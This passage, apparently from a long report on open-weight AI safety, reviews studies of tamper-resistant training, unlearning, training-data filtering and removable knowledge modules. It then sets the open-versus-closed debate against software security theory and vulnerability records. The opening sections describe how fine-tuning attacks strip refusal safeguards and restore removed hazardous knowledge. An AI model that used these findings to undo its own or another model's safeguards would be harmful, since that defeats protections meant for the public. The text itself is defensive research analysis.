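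These defences have a poor record in independent tests. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Methods that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge or fluency. Tse and colleagues describe similar problems with unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Some methods seem to hide the knowledge instead, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back.

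Five of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested had extra defences of this kind. All five were versions of the same Llama model, and each failed against at least one attack. An attack's success can depend heavily on its settings, so the researchers used 40 trials to search for effective settings for each combination of attack and model. A developer who tests a defence with only a few settings may think it is strong when the attack was badly tuned.

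These findings are a point in favour of openness. Because the inventors had published the weights of the five defended models, Hossain and colleagues could attack the same files that the original papers described, without having to rebuild the models. With a closed model, they could at most have used the company's fine-tuning service, within its limits. Tamper resistance is a claim about what happens when someone changes the weights, so publishing them allows an unusually direct test.

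The study covers only safeguards based on refusal. None of the tested defences withstood every attack, but the study didn't test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data takes a different approach, since an attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never had. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but the researchers trained some of them only on text filtered for biological hazards.

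The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless. A gentler version, used for the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier that put the harmless ones back. This step cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

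The team measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing, so the team first removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On a harder version of the test that didn't show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

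O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened circuit breaking.

The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per processor-hour. So the result is a large improvement on other defences, but it doesn't show that the models would resist someone with a few thousand dollars and a good collection of papers. Getting the right data may be harder than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle the data is.

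Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. But experts are better than novices at finding and using such papers, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

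The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't help much and often increased the models' knowledge of the subject, perhaps because they learned its vocabulary even from false documents.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way. This doesn't directly contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter flagged and compared otherwise identical models, which makes their evidence about filtering cleaner. OpenAI left much of the biology in and compared two different models. Its models were also far more capable, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether models that learn more from each document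 need stricter filters.

The method seems to work for whole areas of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is also unclear how a developer could remove the knowledge needed to attack computers without also removing the knowledge needed to defend them.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

With filtering, a developer has to choose one set of knowledge for all users. A company that wanted to offer virology to trusted laboratories and withhold it from the public would have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method, GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

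GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where h is the input, E₁ is the large shared part, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns from the text, while the shared part learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge should therefore end up in the module. The developer can switch the module off for ordinary users, or delete it before publishing the weights.

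The researchers trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. GRAM came close to the results of filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed only one run. Its four modules can be switched on or off in any combination, so that run could in principle produce 16 versions.

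GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on the subject equally well, so a lower score means more successful removal. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. The filter missed the unlabelled virology texts, but GRAM seems to have directed much of what the model learned from them into the virology module.

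The researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not what it could help someone do, so a score of 0.60 doesn't show that the model is harmless. Nor does it mean that the model kept 60% of its dangerous knowledge, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is just knowing English. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective as the models grew, but the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The team hasn't tested how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

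There is even less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 1/600 as much as O'Brien and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that this represents a limited attacker. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method, whose effects fine-tuning mostly reversed. Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could use GRAM for open-weight releases, but they haven't shown that it would withstand a serious attempt to undo it.

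### When resistance to change is unwelcome

Tamper resistance can also preserve something harmful. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of protections against unauthorised image editing, points out that the same property could make a backdoor, a bias or an unreasonable restriction hard to remove. For example, a government that required a model to avoid certain political subjects might use tamper resistance to stop people from removing that restriction.

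It could also hinder testers who use fine-tuning to examine a model. Their failure to draw out knowledge would be good news if the model lacked that knowledge. But if the model had it and had learned to resist fine-tuning, the result would mislead them, and a later attacker with a better method might succeed.

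## Why would openness make software safer, and what does theory say?

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* with the release of Llama 3.1. He called it "well-accepted" that open source software tends to be more secure, because its developers work more transparently. He applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a model many people can examine is less likely to cause harm by accident.

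An open letter from the technology industry, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), repeated the argument on 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026). According to the letter, open source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. The letter also acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent any American ban or limit on open weights.

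The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270. Many of them have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and gains from every new model that adds to demand. Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

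Anthropic sells access to closed models and did not sign the letter. In October it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, and cheap open competitors could reduce what it can charge. Its chief executive rejects the accusation that it is protecting its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Google and OpenAI signed even though most of their models are closed, so a company's position can't be fully predicted from its products.

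The letter's wording is more cautious than Zuckerberg's. One good example is enough to show that transparency *can* be more secure, but a government deciding whether to restrict open weights needs to know what usually happens. For that purpose, the argument needs three premises:

1. Open source software is generally more secure than comparable closed software.
2. It is more secure because anyone can read its code.
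3. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the same advantages as publishing source code.

If open source software is more secure, the reason may be that it attracts better programmers, not that anyone can read the code. In that case, publishing the weights of a finished model would not make the model safer, because the people who trained it have already done their work. Theory can help us work out whether and when letting everyone read a program makes it more secure.

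### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that security shouldn't depend on a secret design comes from cryptography. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the enemy doesn't know the key. The key is a short secret, such as a word or number, that the sender and receiver share.

This is sensible because keys are much easier to replace than methods. An army whose enemy captures a cipher manual would have to invent a new cipher and retrain its clerks, but it can change a key overnight. Standard modern ciphers are also public, and only the key is secret. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

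Kerckhoffs's principle requires a designer to assume that the enemy knows the method. Fabien Petitcolas, who put the 1883 article online, points out that the principle doesn't require anyone to publish the method. A company can therefore follow it fully and keep its source code private, so the principle supports open source less than people often suppose. *Increased Security Through Open Source* makes the much stronger claim that complete openness offers the most security.

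The principle also concerns designs that rely on a secret key to keep people out. Open source programs often work this way, because the published code doesn't include users' passwords and keys. An open-weight model has no equivalent key, because its trained refusals are in the published weights and the developer withholds nothing an attacker would need to bypass them.

### The many-eyes argument

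Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open source, gave a reason to think that publication actively improves software. In the late 1990s, his *Release Early, Release Often* tried to explain why Linux, an operating system written by thousands of loosely organised volunteers, worked so well. Raymond's answer was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and fellow developers, someone will soon notice almost any problem, and someone will find the fix obvious. He named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

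Raymond's explanation is that finding bugs is easier to divide among people than writing code. Ten programmers writing one program together spend much of their time coordinating, but ten people looking for bugs can each work alone and report to whoever maintains the code. They also use the program in different ways and have different skills, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. And because volunteers choose their projects, the people who send in fixes tend to be interested and competent.

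Having many reviewers could greatly increase the chance of finding a flaw. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of noticing it, 100 reviewers have a 63% chance of finding it, and 500 have a 99% chance. But if the flaw is in the mathematics of a cipher and a typical reviewer has only a 0.01% chance of noticing it, 500 reviewers have about a 5% chance. These figures count only people who have read the code, who may be far fewer than those who could read it.

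In *Wide Open Source*, published by SecurityFocus, Elias Levy questioned whether people read open source code. He described how Trusted Information Systems gave customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall, expecting them to check its security, and received very little feedback. "Nobody, it seems, is reading the source," he wrote. He added that defenders sometimes learned of a flaw in open source software only when they found an attacker's tools on a machine.

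The *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO*, a guide for programmers, objects that Gauntlet wasn't open source at the time, which weakens it as an example. Customers could read the code, but the company kept extensive rights over it. Customers therefore had less reason to do unpaid work on the company's product than on a program they were free to modify and share.

John Viega originally wrote Mailman, an open-source program for running email lists. He recalls in Datamation that it contained serious security holes for three years. Anyone with a basic knowledge of security could have found them in seconds with a standard text-search command. Thousands of people installed the program, but nobody reported the holes. Viega concluded that everyone had assumed someone else had checked.

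Organising volunteers doesn't necessarily solve this. According to eWeek, a project called Sardonix tried to arrange security reviews of open source code, but nobody did them and the funding ran out. Review also tends to concentrate on famous projects. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier (2020) repeats his 1999 point that he could name a dozen open source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated, whereas many very good engineers had examined the security code in Linux.

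Raymond's argument is also hard to apply to security because he was mainly explaining why Linux rarely crashed. A crash annoys users, which gives them a reason to report it. A security hole may cause no trouble until someone exploits it, so ordinary use is a poor way to find one. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, whom the guide also quotes, saw no reason to believe that many eyes would find such holes.

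The many-eyes argument explains how openness could help people find flaws. But those people include attackers, and the argument alone does not show that defenders gain more than attackers do.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that under certain idealised conditions the two effects cancel exactly. He explains the result in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The result builds on earlier work on how testing makes software more reliable.

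Suppose that a program has many flaws, and that flaw i causes a failure on average Eᵢ times per hour of testing. A flaw with Eᵢ = 0.1 therefore turns up about once in ten hours. Testers remove each flaw the first time they see it. The chance that flaw i is still there after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt), so the expected failure rate of the program at that point is

E(t) = Σᵢ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

Flaws that occur much more often than once in t hours add little to the expected failure rate because testers have almost certainly removed them, and much rarer flaws add little because they hardly ever cause a failure. A flaw contributes most when Eᵢ = 1/t, and its contribution is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. The expected failure rate of a program that started with N flaws is therefore at most N/(et), a limit that is inversely proportional to the time spent testing.

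In a large program, the flaws range from very obvious to extremely obscure. As testers remove the easy ones, slightly harder ones become the main cause of failure. Anderson argues that over a wide range of t, the total is then close to

E(t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code, and a lower K is better. The formula is exact if the number of flaws with rates between ε and ε + dε is (K/ε)dε, because the two ε's cancel:

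E(t) = ∫₀^∞ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t

This matches a rule of thumb among engineers who build safety-critical systems. They expect to test a large program for at least 100,000 hours to get it to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Now suppose the company keeps the source code secret, and this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Testers now find flaw i at the rate Eᵢ/λ, so t hours of testing remove only as many flaws as t/λ hours would have removed with the source. Someone who had the source could therefore find the remaining flaws at the rate K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But attackers don't have it either, which slows them by the same factor:

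(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

In theory, attackers find flaws in closed software at the same rate as in open source software. Suppose K = 1, testers spend t = 10,000 hours on a program, and working without the source makes finding flaws λ = 5 times slower. If the program is open, attackers find a flaw at a rate of 1/10,000 per hour. If it is closed, the testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours with the source, so attackers who had the source would find flaws at a rate of 1/2,000 per hour. Attackers without it work at a fifth of that speed, which brings the rate back to 1/10,000 per hour.

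The two programs are equally hard to attack, but the closed one still contains flaws that testers would have found with the source. Secrecy offsets these extra flaws by slowing attackers down. If someone steals the source code, the attackers' rate immediately rises to 1/2,000. Kerckhoffs warned about this danger, and it supports the letter's point that relying on closed systems isn't inherently safe because they "can be breached".

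Anderson allowed that openness could still make a difference in practice. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that several kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. But when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to mobile phone companies, small differences in the rules enormously changed how much they earned. The theorem helped economists see which conditions to examine, and Anderson hoped his result would help security researchers in the same way.

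### When testers and attackers are not slowed equally

The cancellation requires that secrecy slow testers and attackers by the same factor. Extending Anderson's calculation, let λ_D be the factor for defenders and λ_A the factor for attackers. The rate at which attackers find flaws in the closed program is then

(λ_D/λ_A) × K/t

compared with K/t for the open one. If only the company's own staff test the program, and they have the source, λ_D is 1. With λ_A = 5, the closed program is five times harder to attack. Openness can then come out ahead only by bringing more than five times as much useful testing. This is what the many-eyes argument promises, and it is why Levy's doubt about whether anyone reads the code matters so much.

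Anderson thinks the advantage of private testing usually fades. A company might employ dozens of testers for months, but tens of thousands of customers may then try an early version without seeing the source. If staff spend 10,000 hours testing with the source and customers spend a million hours without it, then at λ = 5 the customers' work is equivalent to 200,000 hours with the source, for a total of 210,000. Attackers then find flaws at a rate of 1/(5 × 210,000), or 1/1,050,000. If everyone had used the source, the rate would have been 1/1,010,000, which is nearly the same. Like Raymond's argument, this conclusion depends on customers testing for security and reporting what they find.

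The programmers' guide suggests that λ_D may be larger than λ_A for many closed products. Attackers can use a disassembler, a tool that converts a finished program back into readable instructions, and they have a strong motive to do so. Independent defenders rarely look for flaws without the source. If secrecy slows attackers by a factor of 2 and defenders by a factor of 10, the closed program is five times easier to attack than the open one.

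### Opening a program that used to be closed

Anderson's formula describes programs that have been open or closed throughout their testing. A company that publishes the source of an existing closed product gives attackers an immediate advantage, because they can now find all the flaws that secrecy had concealed. In the example with K = 1, t = 10,000 and λ = 5, their rate jumps from 1/10,000 to 1/2,000. After s more hours of testing with the source, it falls to

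1/(2,000 + s)

so it takes 8,000 hours to get back to where it was before publication. If the program had stayed closed for those 8,000 hours, the rate would have been 1/18,000. The disadvantage shrinks with time, and after 100,000 hours the rates are 1/102,000 and 1/110,000. On these assumptions, the open version never quite catches up, but it can overtake the closed one if publication attracts enough additional testers.

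InterBase, a database program owned by the software company Borland, went through something like this. According to the guide, Borland deliberately added a backdoor between 1992 and 1994 that gave outsiders control of any InterBase database, and it stayed there for at least six years. Borland published the source code in July 2000, and by December volunteers working on the code had found the backdoor, which they quickly fixed. Publishing the code made the backdoor easier for attackers to find during those months, but they could already have found it by searching the compiled program for readable text. Nobody knows whether any did. The guide concludes more generally that a newly opened program often starts out less secure and may become much more secure after a few years.

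### If nobody fixes the flaw

Anderson lists several other assumptions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent and similar in kind, and people must come across them at random. Above all, each flaw must disappear as soon as a tester finds it, but in practice the developer has to write a patch and users have to install it.

Both steps can be slow. A study of IBM's mainframe software found that IBM fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Patches cost money to test and distribute, and customers may sensibly delay installing one in case it breaks something they rely on. When Anderson was writing, most attacks over networks used published flaws for which a patch already existed. In O'Reilly's *Open Source and Security*, a programmer describes agonising over when to announce a flaw. When he did, many users took no action, and a worm (a program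 that copies itself from machine to machine) spread among them.

Disclosing a flaw could do more harm than good overall if enough users are slow to install the patch. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that if a program has a great many independent flaws, fixing one barely slows down an attacker who is looking for any of them. Users who install the patch are therefore only slightly safer, while those who don't are in much more danger because attackers no longer need to find the flaw themselves. Some economists disagreed and recommended faster disclosure, or more legal liability for software companies, partly because companies may fix very little without pressure.

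This assumption is especially hard to satisfy in open source because many separate projects may use the same code. The guide praises the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for reviewing code very carefully. But they didn't always report flaws to the original authors, so other versions could remain vulnerable after OpenBSD's was fixed. The assumption is even harder to satisfy for an open-weight model, because nobody can make people replace copies they have already downloaded.

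### Other ways the symmetry breaks

Some departures from the ideal case favour open source. Programmers may write better code if they expect strangers to read it, which would lower K. Vincent Rijmen, who helped design the encryption standard AES, similarly said that openness forces people to write more clearly and adhere to standards. Anderson adds that open source projects may attract unusually able people, such as computer science graduate students, while commercial deadlines make even good programmers careless. For AI, the prospect of outside scrutiny might make a developer more careful before it publishes a model, but talented volunteers can't improve training that has already happened.

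Variety among testers also helps. One person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and the next may still find several bugs quickly because they use it differently. Adding new testers can therefore uncover more bugs than giving the old ones more time. This supports Raymond's argument, though a closed product with many customers benefits too.

Openness can also help when a company hides flaws to protect its reputation, because outsiders don't depend on the company to fix open source software. Anderson's group had long experience of firms that kept quiet about flaws and released patches only when publicity forced them to. The group once warned a company before publishing a flaw, and its staff spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

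Secrecy can also hide closely related weaknesses. Banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash cards for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one made it easier to find the next. The years without a known attack had been poor evidence of the processors' security.

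Other effects favour attackers whether or not the code is open. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and so has about a one in a thousand chance of having fixed the one the attacker found. This imbalance remains if openness helps both sides search faster.

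Attackers can also concentrate their effort. Anderson describes the argument that a hostile government might study one dull component of Linux, such as the software for a smartcard reader, far more closely than any volunteer would. Source code makes it easier to see which parts are new, and experienced testers know that new code has most of the bugs. A large enough community may include someone who enjoys examining smartcard software, but that isn't guaranteed.

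The economist Hal Varian's work helps explain why volunteers may do too little. When security depends on everyone's combined effort, each person gets only a small part of the benefit of their own work, so they do less than would be best for the group. Security still improves as more people join. Mailman's users were in this position. Any of them could have spent an afternoon checking the code, and thousands of others would have benefited.

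Anderson does not say which of these effects is largest, because that depends on how real programs are written and maintained. He suggests comparing programs that have split into an open and a closed version, since both versions would start with the same K.

### When disclosure helps defenders

In Anderson's model, every attack is a search for unknown flaws. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton administration, considered secrecy more generally. He wanted to explain why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers have good reason to hide their defences.

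Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but if that intruder survives and warns others, they will walk around it. The owner can make the pit useful again by moving it between attacks, because intruders then no longer know where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each one, and they can't share what they learn.

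Popular software is in almost the opposite position, because attackers can buy a copy and try thousands of attacks at home without risk. An attack that works once will work against everyone who runs the same version, and attackers can share it online. Swire reaches similar conclusions about firewalls and encryption. Surveillance is different, because an intruder who falls into a pit discovers it but may walk past a hidden camera without ever noticing it. An organisation might therefore gain from publishing the design of its locks while keeping its camera positions secret.

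Swire (2004) argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that whether to disclose depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The table gives his four categories with an example of each.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a street map | Open source: code that outsiders can improve |
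| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a bank's account of how thieves broke in |

Disclosure is clearly worthwhile in the open source category and clearly harmful in the military one. When disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot, the best option may be to tell only the defenders, as banks do when they privately warn each other about a new kind of fraud.

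Putting software in the open source category requires three assumptions: attackers learn little new from disclosure, disclosure leads to better defences, and those defences reach everyone who needs them. Swire compares the first assumption to the strong form of the efficient markets theory in finance, in which share prices already reflect everything anyone knows, including inside information. Similarly, if attackers already knew about every flaw, disclosing one would be harmless. It is plausible that they already know a trick that criminals have used for months, but not a flaw that a researcher found yesterday.

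Some evidence counts against the claim that openness makes software safer. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. But the study concerns announcements of known flaws. Publishing source code helps attackers less directly, because they still have to find the flaws.

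Adam Shostack, a security specialist who discussed the model on his blog, Shostack + Friends, thinks estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire allows. A defender who underestimates it may expect a secret to last for weeks when attackers can work it out much sooner. The problem also affects decisions to publish, because a developer who overestimates what attackers already know will think publication is safer than it is.

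Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a product has many users outside the organisation, when friendly users can't be told without also informing attackers, and when nobody has the authority to make all users adopt a better defence. An army, by contrast, can identify its own soldiers, brief them privately and order them to act. Software that users install and maintain themselves fits Swire's conditions well, but a company that runs a service on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer without telling anyone.

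Companies decide what to disclose for competitive reasons as well as security ones, as Swire recognised in a follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company may keep something secret to protect its profits, or publish it because an open standard attracts customers. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to support open weights, and Anthropic to oppose them, regardless of how they affect AI safety.

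## Does the record show that open source software is more secure?

Anderson showed that open and closed programs are equally hard to attack under ideal conditions. Researchers have mostly used public records of flaws and patches to find out how far real software departs from that ideal. These records are plentiful but hard to interpret.

### A comparison of 17 programs

In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Schryen compared 17 widely used software packages, eight open source and nine closed. He chose programs that do similar jobs, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer, and took records of their flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. He then searched vendors' websites and other databases by hand for patches.

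The database rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Schryen took the median rating for each package. The median of those medians was 5.7 for open source and 6.8 for closed. The median share of highly severe flaws, rated 7 or above, was 30% for open packages and 46% for closed ones. Both differences favour open source, but neither was statistically significant. If the two groups didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time for the severity ratings (p = 0.11) and 6% of the time for the shares of highly severe flaws.

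The test could easily have missed a real difference because there were so few packages. It compares every open package with every closed one, for a total of 8 × 9 = 72 pairs. The closed package had the higher median in 52.5 pairs, counting ties as half, and about 57 were needed to pass the usual 5% threshold. Schryen therefore failed to show a difference, but did not show that there is none.

He also counted the flaws for which he could find no patch about four weeks after his list ended. The median share of flaws without a patch was 17.6% for open packages and 30.4% for closed ones. The table shows four of his matched pairs.

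| Type | Open package | Published flaws | Unpatched | Closed package | Published flaws | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Firefox 2 | 167 | 20% | Internet Explorer 7 | 74 | 66% |
| Email | Thunderbird 1 | 110 | 5% | Outlook Express 6 | 23 | 65% |
| Web server | Apache 2 | 80 | 26% | IIS 5 | 83 | 48% |
| Office | OpenOffice 2 | 19 | 21% | Microsoft Office 2003 | 99 | 4% |

No open package did worse than Apache, which left 26% of its flaws unpatched, and Schryen suggests that open source development may prevent "extremely bad" patching. But all five closed packages that did worse than Apache came from Microsoft. Microsoft's Office 2003 had the best record of any package, and Apple, Oracle and IBM left only a few flaws unpatched. Microsoft's bad results are also less alarming because it fixed the worst flaws first. In Internet Explorer, the median severity was 9.3 for patched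 flaws and 5.0 for unpatched ones. Schryen concludes that a vendor's own policy matters more than whether its code is public.

He also found no sign that letting any volunteer contribute made a difference. The pattern in which new flaws were discovered was much the same whether a project was open to everyone or controlled by a small group.

### Why counts of published flaws mislead

Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out within a week of each other, and Firefox had more than twice as many published flaws. That doesn't show that Firefox was less secure. If a program has N flaws, people find a share f of them and publish a share d of what they find, the public count is

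N × f × d

Suppose program A has 200 flaws, and its users and developers find, publish and fix 60% of them. The public count is 120, and 80 flaws remain. Program B has 400 flaws, but people find only 10% of them. Its public count is 40, and 360 flaws remain even if the vendor fixes every one it knows about. Judged by the public counts, program B looks three times as secure, but it has more than four times as many flaws left.

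The search effort can change suddenly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. The count rose because Mozilla had a better way to search, not because Firefox had become ten times worse.

Developers also differ in whether they publish the flaws they fix. A company can fix a flaw that its own staff found and never announce it. OpenBSD's developers also fixed many flaws without reporting them in the project's early years, so the public record can make open projects look more secure than they were, too. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), a study of trends in the public catalogue of flaws, warns that its data came from an "uncontrolled population" of reports by researchers with different interests.

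Security specialists have disagreed about how much a bad record should count against a program. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long history of bugs is weak evidence about security today. He preferred to judge a program by who had examined it, how thoroughly, and how complex the latest flaws were. If experts now find only very intricate flaws, the easy ones are probably gone. Cowan (2006), in *Re*, replied that past performance is still among the best predictors, because security usually changes only gradually, for example when developers learn more about it or a new maintainer takes over. Both can be right, since a record of careless mistakes is a reason to distrust a team, but a high count alone may only mean that many people looked.

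### Following one program over time

One way around the problem is to follow the same code for years and see whether people find flaws in it less often. Rescorla looked for such a decline across several programs in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and couldn't rule out that the rate stays constant. If so, finding and patching flaws does little to reduce the number that remain.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter) tested this on OpenBSD, whose developers were known for reviewing their code. The study collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version studied, released in May 1998. People found 55 of the 87 in the first seven of fifteen release periods and 32 in the remaining eight. The study found strong statistical evidence that the rate of discovery was falling.

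It fell slowly, though. These old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years after the study began, and the true figure must be higher because undiscovered flaws couldn't be counted. Any OpenBSD user could have read the faulty code throughout that time. About 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since 1998, so any undiscovered flaws in that code were still there.

The researchers couldn't tell how many people were looking for flaws or how hard they tried, so reports might have become rarer because people lost interest. A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, makes that explanation less likely. It extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They conclude that both programs became more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

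Open source programs differed widely in the same study. Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code as OpenBSD, but its flaws didn't last as long on average. The researchers think this may be because Firefox has many more developers. Having more developers may therefore help a project find flaws sooner, even if it doesn't have fewer of them.

Having more developers may even mean more flaws. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a known security flaw as files changed by fewer developers. This doesn't refute Raymond, because his argument was about people who look for bugs, and Meneely and Williams counted people who edit the code.Èven the difference they found could be largely explained by the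 fact that busy files tend to be large and complicated. But open projects often draw their reviewers and authors from the same group of people, and having more authors can create problems.

Only Rescorla's study included closed programs. According to Ozment and Schechter, he found no convincing decline in the rate for the closed Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 or for the open source FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did fall for Red Hat 6.2, a version of Linux, but other factors may explain that. The OpenBSD and Firefox studies are good evidence that sustained attention can improve public code, but they don't show whether the same attention would have improved private code just as much.

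### How quickly vendors fix flaws

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives every vendor the same 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. This makes its records unusually suitable for comparing vendors. Schoen (2022) analysed 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix a flaw, compared with 44 for Google, 46 for Mozilla, 69 for Apple, 83 for Microsoft and 109 for Oracle.

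The fastest vendor at fixing flaws was an open source project, and the slowest were companies best known for closed products. But Oracle's average is based on seven flaws and Linux's on 25. Schoen suspects that Microsoft was slow partly because it releases most patches once a month. A fix in Linux also doesn't protect anyone until the makers of phones, servers and other products that contain Linux pass it on.

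Repair times for open source browsers also varied widely. Because their code is public, Schoen could measure separately how long developers took to write a patch and how long they took to deliver it.

| Browser or engine | Report to public patch | Public patch to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| Firefox | 17 days | 21 days | 38 days |
| WebKit (Apple) | 12 days | 61 days | 73 days |

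WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, took longer in total than Apple's average for all its products. The middle column also shows a drawback of openness. Once a patch appears in a public code repository, an attacker can read it, find the flaw it fixes and attack people who are still waiting for the update. For WebKit, the update came two months after the patch on average. Firefox's developers hold back security patches until shortly before a release, so even an open project benefits somewhat from secrecy.

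Phones are a closer comparison, and the difference between open and closed software almost disappears there. Apple took an average of 70 days to fix flaws in iOS, while Samsung and Google each took 72 days for their versions of Android, which is built largely on open source code.

### Heartbleed

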